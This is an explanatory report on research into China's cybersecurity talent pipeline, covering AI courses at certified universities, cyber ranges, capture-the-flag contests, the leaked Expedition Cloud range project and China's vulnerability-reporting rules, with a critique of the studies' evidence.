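# CSET's research on China's AI-trained hackers, cyber ranges and hacking contests

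## What did CSET find about AI teaching in China's cybersecurity schools?

Dakota Cary is an analyst who studies how China builds its ability to hack foreign networks. In 2021 and 2022 he worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. His CSET staff biography, *Dakota Cary*, lists studies of AI research at Chinese universities, the Chinese army's efforts to automate finding software flaws, and policies for training more security specialists. He belonged to CSET's CyberAI Project, whose analysts examined how attackers and defenders might use machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) and how attackers might target AI systems. According to his Atlantic Council profile, also titled *Dakota Cary*, he has since become a nonresident fellow at that Washington think tank and a consultant to the security company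 SentinelOne.

Cary worked largely from Chinese-language course lists, staff pages, admissions directories, government notices and state media articles that Chinese institutions had put online. He saved copies of many in a web archive so that readers can check his work against the originals. He also used US indictments and security companies' reports. This method can miss information because a university can take a page down or never publish it, and the schools closest to the military have the most reason to do so.

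A few terms recur throughout his studies. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is code or a technique that takes advantage of one. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, which is why spies and criminals value it.

China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), conducts most of the country's cyberespionage abroad, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). The armed forces, called the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also have hacking units, which in 2021 belonged to a branch called the Strategic Support Force. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police. The state also draws on companies and universities through *military-civil fusion*, the policy of sharing technology,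 facilities and people between civilian and military bodies. Security companies call the most capable hacking teams, many of them state-backed, *advanced persistent threats* (APTs) and number them APT1, APT3 and so on.

### Eight of 11 against one of 20

Cary (2021), in *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline*, compared the cybersecurity schools certified by the Chinese government with US programmes that had a similar certificate, checking whether each offered a class on AI or machine learning.

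The Chinese certificate, World-Class Cybersecurity School, dates from 2017, when the Ministry of Education and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, gave it to seven universities. They gave it to four more in 2019. Universities apply voluntarily, and Cary found no benefit beyond prestige. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress, Cary (2022) traced the idea to the US scheme, in which federal agencies certify universities as Centers of Academic Excellence. In 2021 that scheme had branches for cyber defence, cyber research and cyber operations. Cary chose cyber operations for his comparison because that certificate is more technical than the defence one, excludes two-year degrees, and has fewer holders.

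No unit in the US cyber operations syllabus has AI or machine learning in its title. DoD's *2021 CAE Cyber Operations (CAE-CO) Knowledge Units* (2021) lists ten mandatory units, including low-level programming, networking, vulnerabilities and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and 17 optional ones, ranging from cloud security to offensive operations. The NSA's *Criteria for Measurement for CAE in Cyber Operations Fundamental* requires students to complete all ten mandatory units and at least four optional ones. China does not publish its criteria, but Cary inferred that AI was optional there too, because some of its certified schools taught AI and others apparently did not.

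CSET reported an AI or machine-learning class at eight of the 11 Chinese schools. It found one among the 20 US programmes, an optional class at Northeastern University in Boston.

Cary argued from this that China may gain an advantage that grows with each graduating class. Each year the Chinese schools graduate some people who know both subjects, and over time these people spread through companies and state agencies. In the United States the same skills stay concentrated in small groups. An organisation whose staff widely understand both fields can invent and adopt AI security tools sooner, and can better protect the AI systems it runs. China's national AI plan of 2017 also called for research on AI and cybersecurity. In 2018 the 13th Bureau of the MSS, which oversees some of the ministry's hacking, cited the certificate as evidence that the supply of talent was improving.

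The count supports only the first step in this chain, and Cary had no figures for how many students took the classes. He found the quality of the courses difficult to assess and thought university rankings were a poor guide to it. Southeast University, for example, ranked between 500th and 600th in the world but had received money to improve China's information-warfare capabilities. The structure and content of the courses varied widely, and he cautioned that any advantage would depend on much more than the curriculum. In his conclusion, he wrote that China's short head start and "haphazard program structure" gave it no significant advantage if the United States acted promptly. The executive summary makes a stronger claim, that the difference in curriculum "may grant China a growing advantage".

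### How well the count holds up

Cary's appendix gives the evidence behind each entry for the Chinese schools, and it is uneven.

| School | Cary's entry | Evidence in his appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Xidian University | Yes | Optional undergraduate classes in machine learning and in AI and big-data management |
| Wuhan University | Yes | Course list inaccessible; two professors' staff pages name classes on AI and security |
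| Beihang University | Yes | One class on AI and its security uses, for doctoral students |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Yes | AI and security available as separate subjects; no class combining them |
| PLA Information Engineering University | Inaccessible | Website largely inaccessible |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Inaccessible | Course catalogue inaccessible |
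| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Yes | Three of ten graduate research concentrations include AI or machine learning |
| Shandong University | No | One machine-learning class for undergraduates and graduates |
| Sichuan University | Yes | At least one class on AI or machine learning |
| Southeast University | Yes | One optional research class on AI, at all levels |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Yes | One course on AI, at all levels |

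Cary's figure of eight in 11 is too low on his own evidence, because he counts the two schools whose courses he could not see as if they taught no AI. Without them, the share is eight of nine, or 89 per cent. His table also has a "No" for Shandong, but the appendix lists a machine-learning class there for undergraduates and graduates, and he does not explain the difference. If the appendix is right and that class counts, the share is nine of nine.

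"Something he might have counted" is a loose standard. The entry for Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications is based on research concentrations, which are topics a graduate student may work on, not classes. Wuhan's is based on staff pages, which do name classes. Beihang offered its one class to doctoral candidates, and undergraduates there apparently could not study the subject at all. The argument depends on classes that combine AI with security. Going by the appendix's descriptions, only Wuhan and Beihang clearly offered one, and the University of Science and Technology of China clearly did not.

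The US results are a harder problem because Cary gives no rule for counting electives. Optional classes evidently counted, or Northeastern would have had a "No". But his notes cite one catalogue or programme page for each US entry, usually for the certified degree or track, whereas for the Chinese schools he also searched staff lists, admissions directories and research pages. Twelve of the 20 US programmes were part of computer science degrees, and one could reasonably expect the same department to offer a machine-learning elective. A separate AI class was enough for a "Yes" at the University of Science and Technology of China. The same rule might change several of the 19 US "No" entries to "Yes", but the brief doesn't show how many. The degree levels also differ, since thirteen of the US programmes were bachelor's degrees, while a Chinese school could get a "Yes" for a class at any level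 up to the doctorate.

The American and Chinese programs also differed little in whether they required AI classes. Cary stressed that the single American class was optional, but so were the classes at Xidian and Southeast, and he believed that AI was optional across the Chinese scheme.

Despite these problems, China's cybersecurity schools probably do teach AI more often than their American counterparts. The US certificate did not require AI, and most of the programmes built to satisfy it did not list any. But the size of the gap, 73 per cent against 5, should not carry much weight, because it compares a generous search of Chinese universities with a narrow reading of American degree plans.

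### The schools behind the missing entries

The two inaccessible schools leave important gaps in the count. Margin Research's *The PLA Goes Back to School* (2025) describes one of them, the PLA Information Engineering University, as a flagship military school for cyber warfare, so the count has no data for the certified school with the most direct link to military hacking. The other, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is a partner with Wuhan University in the largest training project.

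That project is the National Cybersecurity Center, a 40-square-kilometre campus in Wuhan where construction began in 2017. Cary's July 2021 study for CSET, *China's National Cybersecurity Center*, describes seven centres for research, training and start-up companies, two government-focused laboratories, and a National Cybersecurity School that the two universities run. A committee of the Communist Party's top body for internet policy oversees the project. It is meant to close a shortage that CSET put at 1.4 million cybersecurity professionals, which left companies exposed and the state's hackers overstretched.

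The school's first class had 1,300 students, due to graduate in 2022, and officials hoped for 2,500 graduates a year. That would be 25,000 people in a decade, less than two per cent of the shortage. CSET thought the campus could train half a million people in ten years, but nearly all of them would come from a separate centre for short courses and certificates, with room for 6,000 people a month. The talent argument depends on graduates with both AI and security skills, and these trainees are not in that group, though many may become competent defenders of company networks. For the degree students, the only evidence of AI teaching is two staff pages at Wuhan, and there is none from Huazhong.

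CSET judged that the campus's two government-focused laboratories "likely" conduct research for the state. Cary testified that the MSS's 13th Bureau has an office at one of them, the Combined Cybersecurity Research Institute.

### From classroom to hacking team

Machine learning classes are ordinary at technical universities, but Cary saw the Chinese ones as a security question because some of the universities had past links to state hacking teams. His March 2021 CSET paper, *Academics, AI, and APTs*, identified six such universities whose staff were now researching machine learning for cybersecurity: Hainan, Southeast, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Xidian and Zhejiang universities and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Southeast, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Xidian are also among the 11 certified schools, each with a "Yes" for AI. Counting only certified schools misses some of the most important teaching.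 Zhejiang is not among them, but its students could take classes on attacking and defending AI systems alongside classes on writing intelligence reports.

In his testimony, Cary placed the universities on a spectrum. At one end, they simply train people whom the state later hires. Old web pages show that many graduates of Harbin's cybersecurity school went to the PLA's 54th Research Institute between 2008 and 2014. In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of that institute with stealing data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

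Xidian shows the most direct link between a classroom and a hacking organisation of any case in the testimony. It runs a graduate degree jointly with the Guangdong bureau of an MSS body that evaluates information security, the same bureau that managed the contractors known as APT3. Xidian handles admissions and awards the degrees, while the bureau provides practical training and assigns MSS employees as mentors. Students work on research projects that meet what the programme calls the bureau's "actual needs".

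US prosecutors indicted a Hainan University professor who allegedly recruited students from campus hacking contests and offered bounties for vulnerabilities. At Southeast University, a professor held a contest in which students earned points by trying to enter the network of a US defence contractor. Cary's testimony dates the contest to 2015, but *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research*, The Record's news report on his earlier study, dates it to 2014. Technical traces link the professor and the contest to the attempted break-in, but Cary allowed that the professor may instead have been using university equipment to help a contractor carry it out.

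Cary put Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose cybersecurity programme shares a site with a PLA base, at the far end. Between 2010 and 2014 journalists linked university computers and email addresses to PLA hacking campaigns. Cary acknowledged that such traces had since faded but argued that the university "almost certainly still supports operations". He based this partly on the university's description of its research, which includes "APT attack testing and defense", and called this a bold admission. The phrase could equally describe a defensive laboratory that tests networks against advanced attackers, so the shared site and the earlier traces are better evidence.

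Cary thought most Chinese universities probably do no more than ordinary teaching. But in 2017 the Strategic Support Force signed an agreement with six universities and three state defence companies, under which the universities recommend promising students for recruitment. The full text of the agreement is not public. Two of the six universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China, are on the certified list.

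Most of the AI papers from the six universities were about defence, such as spotting unusual traffic, classifying malware and detecting intrusions. The professor behind the Southeast contest was working on anomaly detection. A smaller group of papers dealt with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is useful for both attack and defence. Published work may understate the share of offensive research, and Cary suspected it did at Harbin, which holds clearance for top-secret projects. Of the 51 AI papers he found there, 49 concerned medicine. He took the scarcity of security papers as a sign of unpublished research, and pointed to laboratory descriptions and government reports that mention such work. His inference depends on those mentions, because a lack of papers could equally mean that the university had little to publish.

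### What the two countries have changed since

In 2021, Cary recommended that the agencies behind the US certificate follow a set of pilot classes combining AI and cybersecurity and, if they worked, add AI to the certification criteria. The pilots grew out of an April 2020 call for proposals on bringing AI into cybersecurity degrees from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research. Of the 24 projects that received funding, 13 were piloting classes that taught both subjects, with results due by September 2022.

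The agencies have since added AI in a different form. Towson University's *Building a cyber AI workforce* reports that the NSF gave the Maryland university about $530,000 in early 2024 to lead the design of an AI programme for certified schools. Officials announced the programme, CyberAI, at a symposium in April 2025, according to the CAE Community, the network of certified schools. It has two versions, one on securing AI systems and one on using AI for security work. Students in the second study machine learning, mathematics, networking and AI for security assessment, and choose between defensive and offensive applications of AI.

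Few schools have an approved CyberAI programme so far. NIST's July 2026 slides, *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI*, list 12, out of more than 490 schools that hold some certificate in the wider scheme by the DoW CIO's count. Three of the 12, Dakota State, Old Dominion and the University of Arizona, were among Cary's 20, and he had entered "No" for each. The slides trace the programme to February 2024 and don't mention the 13 pilots, so his recommendation may have had little to do with it.

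CyberAI also adds to the older certificates without changing them. Under the draft rules in NCAE-C's *Program Validation Requirements and Application Process For Cyber AI Programs of Study* (2024), a school must already hold the cyber defence or cyber operations certificate before it can apply. In January 2026 the CAE Community invited proposals for new optional units in cyber operations and said it did not intend to change the existing ones. AI therefore still appears to be optional for the cyber operations certificate. Some schools have gone further than the rules require. The University of Arizona's master's degree in *Cyber Operations* now has a compulsory course on AI foundations, although Cary's "No" concerned the bachelor's degree. The NSF's long-running cybersecurity scholarships now cover AI as well, and the NSF plans to support up to 25 projects a year.

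The clearest new development in China is the country's first stand-alone university for cybersecurity, in Wuhan, which the Ministry of Education approved in March 2026, with enrolment from that autumn. The state newspaper Global Times reported this in *China's first university focused on cybersecurity to start enrollment in autumn 2026* (2026), but did not say whether the university belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center in the same city. AI is one of the university's four opening majors, alongside data science, software engineering and computer science. The university aims to train people for government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and central state-owned companies, and plans 13 laboratories and 28 training bases with firms that include the security company 360. A full major in AI is a much larger commitment than the single class behind Cary's "Yes" for Beihang, Southeast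 and Shanghai Jiao Tong. However, this is only one new institution, and for the 11 schools, Cary's table describes course lists that were already up to four years old when he published it.

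## Where do Chinese hackers practise, and who runs the facilities?

Graduates of China's cybersecurity schools still need practice, and a *cyber range* gives them a simulated network to attack and defend. Most ranges consist of virtual machines, programs that each behave like a separate computer. One physical server can run many of them, so an operator can enlarge a range cheaply. The operator can also choose how the machines connect, what software they run and what defences they have.

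A range may imitate a generic office network or copy a particular one, if the builder knows enough about the original. Copies matter most for attacks on physical systems such as power grids and pipelines, where the attacker has to manipulate an *industrial control system*, the specialised computers that run switches, pumps and valves. A wrong command may do nothing or may alert the staff, so a team that wants to cause precise damage often needs to rehearse on something close to the target. Some ranges include real industrial hardware for this reason. Utility staff also use this equipment to learn how to stop such attacks, so an industrial range is weak evidence of an intention to attack.

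### Five ranges with military or security ties

Cary's CSET study *Downrange* (2022) found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built or were building cyber ranges. His appendix gives links for 16 provinces and his case studies add Guizhou and Zhejiang, which makes 18, one short of his total. The count includes ranges for every purpose, from teaching to national defence. Cary examined five with ties to the military or security services. He left out the range at the PLA Information Engineering University because its existence was already well known.

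The range in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, opened in 2016 as a local project, and China's internet regulator later made it the National Big Data Cyber Range. Publications linked to the industry ministry describe equipment that imitates industrial hardware and mention its part in "national offensive and defensive exercises". The agency that oversees the defence industry praised the range's work on military-civil fusion. But Cary found few technical details and named no military unit that trains there.

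The evidence of military use is stronger for Chengdu. Its Guangcheng City range simulates a *smart city*, in which cameras, vehicles and sensors send data to central computers. The range has hosted an annual contest called Peak Geek since 2019. In 2021 more than 30 teams spent 32 hours fighting for control of simulated electricity, transport, water and media systems. PLA teams have taken part alongside public utilities, according to the chief technology officer of Integrity Tech, a Beijing company that builds ranges. An MSS publication called the range the "Zhurihe of cyberspace", after the PLA's most advanced training base. Cary's summary says the contest is meant to replicate Locked Shields, NATO's cyber-defence exercise, but his source is an MSS article that mentioned the NATO event when introducing Peak Geek. He could not tell whether the range copies Chengdu's real network.

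China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a state arms maker that supplies the PLA with satellites and missiles, provided a space range for a contest in late 2021. Teams from utilities and private companies practised attacking space systems, power grids and water plants. No PLA team competed, although one of the companies, Topsec, trains PLA hackers. Cary could not establish whether the range held one satellite or several, or whether any were real. He inferred that CASIC's researchers "likely" used the range between contests and that civilians who had practised there could help the military in a war.

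The evidence is weakest for Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba run together. The lab advertised for people who could build cyber ranges, and it worked with the security company Qi An Xin on attacking and defending industrial control systems. It had also agreed to work with one of the two universities at the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan on research into AI for finding software vulnerabilities. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology has a representative on one of the lab's oversight committees. Cary concluded that "significant work" was under way, but he had no direct evidence that state hackers used the range.

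### How strong was the evidence for AI-planned attacks?

Most of *Downrange*'s claims about AI concern Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Its supercomputer, Cloudbrain-II, was estimated to be half as fast as the world's fastest machine at the time. Within months of opening in 2019, the laboratory issued contracts for an AI cyber range, and Qi An Xin won them. The laboratory's research partners included the National University of Defense Technology, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a defence science laboratory.

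Cary writes in his executive summary that the laboratory "is using a supercomputer" to research AI for cybersecurity. In the body of the study, he writes only that it aims to provide computing power for such work, and the one finished project he describes on the machine is PanGu, a Chinese language model. His view of military use also varies. In a box at the start of the case study, he writes that state hacking teams will "likely" use the laboratory, but in the text he writes that the PLA "may" practise offensive operations there.

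Cary treated Li Jianhua's association with Peng Cheng as one sign of how advanced its ranges were, but did not describe what Li does there. Li is a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor who runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory on AI for attack and defence. In a 2018 article, he argued that ranges should be able to recreate networks quickly, and that AI could help to detect intrusions and make decisions during exercises.

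AI-aided attack planning would start from an *attack graph*, a map of the routes through a network from the first machine an intruder enters to the target. A program could then use *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error, to find the route that defenders are least likely to notice. A range would let it try many routes without alerting anyone. Cary reported that some researchers were working on this method, but he described its use at Peng Cheng only as "one possible scenario".

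More direct evidence came from one of the Guiyang range's few public papers, which mentioned using AI to plan attacks on networks but did not explain how. In 2022, public sources showed that Chinese institutions had the equipment and the interest, but included no example of an AI-planned attack.

### Capture-the-flag contests

Ranges also host *capture-the-flag* contests. In the Jeopardy form, teams solve separate puzzles, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does, and each solution reveals a "flag", a hidden piece of data that earns points. In the attack-defence form, every team receives an identical set of flawed machines and has to find the flaws, protect its own machines and steal flags from its opponents. The flaws are usually already known, whereas exploit contests such as the Tianfu Cup pay for zero-days.

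*Capture the (red) flag*, a 2024 Atlantic Council report by Cary and Benincasa, counted 129 hacking contests in China since 2004, excluding those a university held only for its own students. Of these, 54 recurred: 51 capture-the-flag contests, two exploit contests and one that combined both. A 2018 government notice encouraged ministries to promote contests. The Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security, the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of Education each now support at least one national student event.

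Most of the recurring contests attract between a few hundred and 2,000 entrants a year. The largest is the MPS's Wangding Cup, whose peak attendance is given as more than 35,000 in the report's summary but more than 50,000 in a later passage. The authors warn that all their attendance figures suffer from "significant inflation" because they count entries rather than people, so a student who enters the same contest four years running counts four times. They assumed four people per team where a source gave only the number of teams, and filled in missing years with the average of the others. They call China's contest system the most comprehensive in the world, but their dataset covers only China.

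Some contests help the state find recruits. The MSS's 13th Bureau and the Ministry of Education set up the Information Security Ironman Triathlon in 2016. Ninety students from the first contest went to a closed three-month training camp, and a committee then recommended students to employers in an industry association. Under the 2024 rules, semi-finalists are added to a national talent database, but Cary and Benincasa found so little trace of it that they thought it might never have started operating. They found no formal recruitment at the Qiang Wang Cup, which the PLA Information Engineering University co-hosts, but thought it unlikely that the military would pass up the chance to recruit there.

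Chinese intelligence may also take an interest in foreign players. An American who attended Real World CTF in China told CSET researchers that two women, one of them a contest organiser, paid for his group's dinner and asked for their contact details. CSET describes this as an approach by Chinese intelligence. His account makes that plausible but doesn't show whom the women worked for.

### Did students attack a real target?

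At the end of December 2023, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research, held a contest called the Zhujian Cup for 200 students from 29 universities. Entrants had to fill in a political background form and sign a secrecy pledge. They promised not to disrupt the systems they attacked, to help delete any data they had acquired and to remove any backdoors (hidden ways back into a system) they had installed. These promises would have little purpose on an ordinary cyber range, where the network exists only for the contest.

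Cary and Benincasa suspected that the students had attacked a real intelligence target, though they acknowledged that they had "no conclusive proof". They found no accounts of the contest by participants and no company that had supplied a range, and they noted that New Year's weekend is a good time to catch foreign defenders off duty.

The pledge is good evidence that the target was a real system, but much weaker evidence that the system was foreign, because Chinese teams also attack real domestic networks with permission. ChinaTechNews' *China's New Cyber Strategy* (2026) reported one such exercise in July 2026, with 28 attack teams and targets in five south-western provinces. The Zhujian pledge refers to "authorized attack targets" and forbids students to disclose data about critical infrastructure. These terms would suit a domestic exercise as well as an espionage operation.

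### The companies behind the ranges

Most of the recurring contests use ranges from Integrity Tech or CyberPeace, and evidence now connects both companies to offensive work for the state.

Integrity Tech runs the ranges for at least 26 of the 52 recurring contests that include capture-the-flag, among them the Wangding and Qiang Wang cups. It also won a contract to build a range at the National Cybersecurity Center. The company helps shape teaching too, and CSET's translation of the *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents* (2022) lists it as a lead drafter alongside two of the certified universities, Beihang and the University of Science and Technology of China.

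In September 2024 US authorities took over a *botnet*, a network of hijacked devices, that they traced to Integrity Tech. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the company built and controlled the network of more than 200,000 home routers, cameras and other devices, which let hackers disguise their activity as ordinary internet traffic. Customers could log in to an application with one of the company's brand names and control the devices. The FBI also blamed the company for intrusions that security firms attribute to Flax Typhoon, a group that has targeted government agencies and manufacturers in Taiwan and elsewhere.

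The United States sanctioned the company in January 2025, the UK in December 2025 (UK government, 2025) and the EU in March 2026 (French foreign ministry, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The EU found that Flax Typhoon had used the company's products to reach at least 65,600 devices in six member states, SecurityWeek reported. The company and the Chinese government criticised the US sanctions, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity firm hit by US sanctions over ties to Flax Typhoon*.

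It is less certain whether running contests helped Integrity Tech to hack. Ranges can record how players attack and how defenders respond, and Cary and Benincasa thought the company's range business had probably made its operations more effective. They did not know by how much, and they cited no intrusion in which the company had used contest data.

In *Simulation Meets Reality*, a 2025 conference talk, Danowski and Benincasa identified 120 Chinese companies that provide ranges or attack-defence exercises. They found that Integrity Tech and two other companies that the United States had indicted or sanctioned over links to hacking, i-SOON and Sichuan Silence, all provided range services. These three cases do not show how common alleged hacking is among the 120, because US authorities had singled the three out for it.

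State utilities also run ranges. Talbert's *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs* describes permanent attack and defence teams at China's two state grid companies. One of them, China Southern Power Grid, has a range for rehearsing attacks on power networks. Talbert infers an offensive purpose partly from a 2024 paper in which researchers at a Southern subsidiary generated attacks on Modbus, the dominant protocol in Western grid control systems. But Modbus is an open standard used worldwide, so a Chinese utility also has defensive reasons to test it.

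### The CyberPeace leak

The strongest evidence that Chinese hackers rehearse attacks on foreign networks comes from leaked files from a CyberPeace project called Expedition Cloud. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure*, published in February 2026, examined the project's source code, training material and work reports. The files had turned up on an unsecured server, which had apparently collected them from a developer's infected computer. Independent experts were highly confident that they were authentic.

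CyberPeace designed the system to copy the networks of China's "main operational opponents in the South China Sea and Indochina directions", including their power and transport networks. In an exercise, a reconnaissance group first maps the copied network and looks for ways in. An attack group then chooses an entry point and a route and carries out the operation. The platform records the traffic and the operators' decisions so analysts can replay an attack and compare it with other attempts.

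NetAskari, the blog that first reported the leak, published details of the customer's requirements in *Critical strike*. The customer wanted room for 300 users and a library of templates for building targets, focused on equipment from the American companies Cisco, Fortinet, WatchGuard and Juniper. It also wanted 200 computers around the world and hidden connections that would prevent anyone from tracing attacks, which a closed training network would not obviously need.

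The two accounts differ on whether defenders take part and who the customer is. The Record found no specified role for defenders, but NetAskari describes a design diagram that lists "red/blue team confrontations", exercises between attackers and defenders, among the system's uses. NetAskari identifies the customer as the MPS because the files include a contact list for one of its research departments and an internet address that a provincial police bureau once used. But the requirements document has no letterhead or signature, and The Record says the customer could also be the PLA, the MSS or several buyers.

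Cary told The Record that foreign analysts had never seen Chinese documents explicitly describe targeting foreign networks. He compared the design with Li Jianhua's 2018 paper, which recommended recreating target networks and isolating sensitive parts of a range. Allar Vallaots, an executive at the Estonian range that hosts Locked Shields, thought the strict separation inside the system suggested rehearsal with classified tools more than training.

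Both men also expected the recorded attacks to help automate hacking, and Vallaots described how AI could learn from them to find the best route through a network. Cary's scenario for Peng Cheng involves the same idea, and this system collects suitable data for it. The use of AI is still the experts' inference, and the files do not connect any exercise to a later attack.

### Why has China not carried out a destructive attack?

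When *Downrange* appeared, no government or security company had publicly blamed China for a cyberattack that disrupted or damaged another country's infrastructure. Cary suggested that the reason might be policy rather than a lack of ability. The ranges he described were weak evidence of ability on their own, because they showed that Chinese teams had somewhere to practise but not how skilled those teams were or what foreign systems they could reach. A 2022 US intelligence assessment was stronger evidence, as it judged China "almost certainly" capable of disrupting critical infrastructure.

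Governments have since published much more about Chinese access to such systems. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) dates the turning point to May 2023, when the US cybersecurity agency warned of a state-sponsored campaign called Volt Typhoon. That November MERICS (2023), a German institute that studies China, concluded that China had made no disruptive attacks but that its ranges and long-term access to infrastructure suggested it was preparing for them. In April 2026, according to Talbert, agencies from 11 countries warned that Chinese hackers were placing offensive capabilities on critical infrastructure in advance. Beijing denies such accusations. Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after US authorities seized the web domains of two alleged hacking platforms, a foreign ministry spokesman said the authorities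 had no evidence and accused the United States of preparing attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

*Not Out of Control* (Herpig, 2026), a November study for the European think tank interface, found that no one had yet shown a Chinese campaign to be aimed at disrupting foreign infrastructure, even though Chinese hackers had had access to power, water and transport systems for years. Herpig thought restraint was probably part of the explanation. But some of the access may be too limited to cause disruption, and no situation has yet arisen in which disruption would have served China's aims.

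Cary's choice between policy and inability leaves out the possibility that China has so far had no reason to attack. The evidence since 2022 makes a general lack of ability much less likely, because Chinese hackers have held access for years and at least one customer has ordered copies of foreign power and transport networks for practice. It does not show that they could cut off electricity in a particular city, which would depend on how far they had got into that city's control systems and how well they understood them.

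## What happens to the software flaws that Chinese researchers find?

A hacking team that has practised on a copy of a network still needs a way into the real one. The best way in is often a zero-day, a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about. Until 2017, some of China's top researchers used zero-days to win prizes at foreign contests, whose organisers then reported the flaws to the makers. Since then, the Chinese government has kept those researchers from competing abroad and has written rules that give it early knowledge of the flaws they find.

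Cary did most of his work on this subject after leaving CSET. While there, he wrote an opinion piece for The Hill, a Washington newspaper, about China's 2021 rules on reporting flaws (Cary, *China's New Software Policy Weaponizes Cybersecurity Research*). Two years later, the Atlantic Council published the main study, *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), which traces the government databases that collect vulnerabilities and the organisations that can read them.

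### How Chinese teams left Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest that began in 2007 with a search for flaws in Apple's Mac OS X. Entrants attack fully updated products using zero-days, which are flaws the makers don't yet know about, and win cash if they succeed. The organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, passes details of the flaws to the makers, who in 2018 had 90 days to produce a fix.

Chinese teams came to dominate the Pwn2Own hacking contest, and *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a study for ETH Zürich (Benincasa, 2024), examines their record. Their share of the prize money rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent by 2017, according to *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024). Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Bloomberg that Chinese companies won the top title at every competition from 2016, when the title was introduced, until they stopped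 coming (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2025). He said that in the best demonstration he had seen, a Chinese contestant only had to type an address into the browser of a hardened Windows computer, and code at that address gave the team administrator rights.

In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, criticised Chinese hackers who competed abroad. He told the news site Sina that success there was "imaginary" because flaws shown at a foreign contest could "no longer be used". MIT Technology Review's *How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (2021) reports that he wanted the hackers and their knowledge to "stay in China", where people could recognise the "strategic value" of the flaws. Zhou also sat on a political advisory body to the government.

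At the end of that year the government told at least one company, Beijing Chaitin Technology, not to take part in foreign contests. A Chaitin representative described the instruction to the South China Morning Post (Yang, *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others*). No Chinese team competed at Pwn2Own in March 2018. The contest's director cited "regulatory changes in some countries", and a spokesperson confirmed that he meant China (CyberScoop, *China's government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*). The contest paid out $267,000, less than in some earlier years. In *Pwn2Own 2018*, Childs (2018) thanked several people who had registered and then withdrawn, but did not name them.

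"Ban" is a fair description of the result, but the evidence from the time shows something less formal, with officials privately telling companies to stay away from foreign contests. MIT Technology Review calls it a ban, and Cary and Del Rosso write that the MPS prohibited experts from travelling to foreign contests in 2017. Chaitin, however, described an instruction, and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told CyberScoop that researchers "were told" they could not attend or report flaws to third parties, though they could still report or sell them to the software's makers. CyberScoop contacted ten Chinese researchers about official pressure, and most of those who replied declined to comment. The companies may also have had their own reasons for caution, since the FBI had arrested a Chinese security expert at a US conference in 2017.

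In June 2018, a written rule required entrants in Chinese contests to report the vulnerabilities they found to the government, Cary told Bloomberg. By then, a 2017 instruction had already kept Chinese teams away from foreign organisers.

The first Tianfu Cup followed in November 2018, with more than $1 million in prizes. Qixun Zhao, a researcher at Zhou's company, won the top prize of $200,000 for an exploit that took over an iPhone.

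### How a flaw reaches the state

The 2018 notice covered only contests. Companies also find flaws in their own products, and some pay outsiders to look for them, but no one had to report these flaws to the government. In July 2021 the internet regulator, the MPS and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published rules to close that gap. Since September 2021 a company doing business in China has had to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering it.

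The rules do not expressly require independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry. Researchers may instead tell the product's maker, which must then pass the report to the ministry within two days. Before a patch is out, researchers may publish details only in coordination with the maker and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates an attack. In practice, the duty to report seems to extend beyond a product's maker. Cary and Del Rosso point out that regulators suspended Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, software that Alibaba did not make.

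Reports under these rules join two older collections, and some of them move between databases.

| Route | Who supplies the flaws | Who receives them | Who else has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest notice, 2018 | Entrants in Chinese contests | The government | Unclear |
| Industry ministry's database (NVDB), 2021 | Companies doing business in China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The MPS and CNCERT/CC, the national emergency-response team |
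| China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) | Volunteers, three partner databases and, since 2021, the industry ministry | CNCERT/CC | Security companies and institutes, including an MSS office |
| MSS database (CNNVD) | 151 security companies, as of 2023 | The MSS's 13th Bureau | Probably MSS hacking teams |

Cary and Del Rosso's main discovery is the link between the industry ministry and CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC shares vulnerability data with partners so that they can protect their customers. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the PLA contractor Topsec and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches "APT attack and defense". A company that reports a flaw to comply with a product-security rule may therefore also be telling an intelligence service about it.

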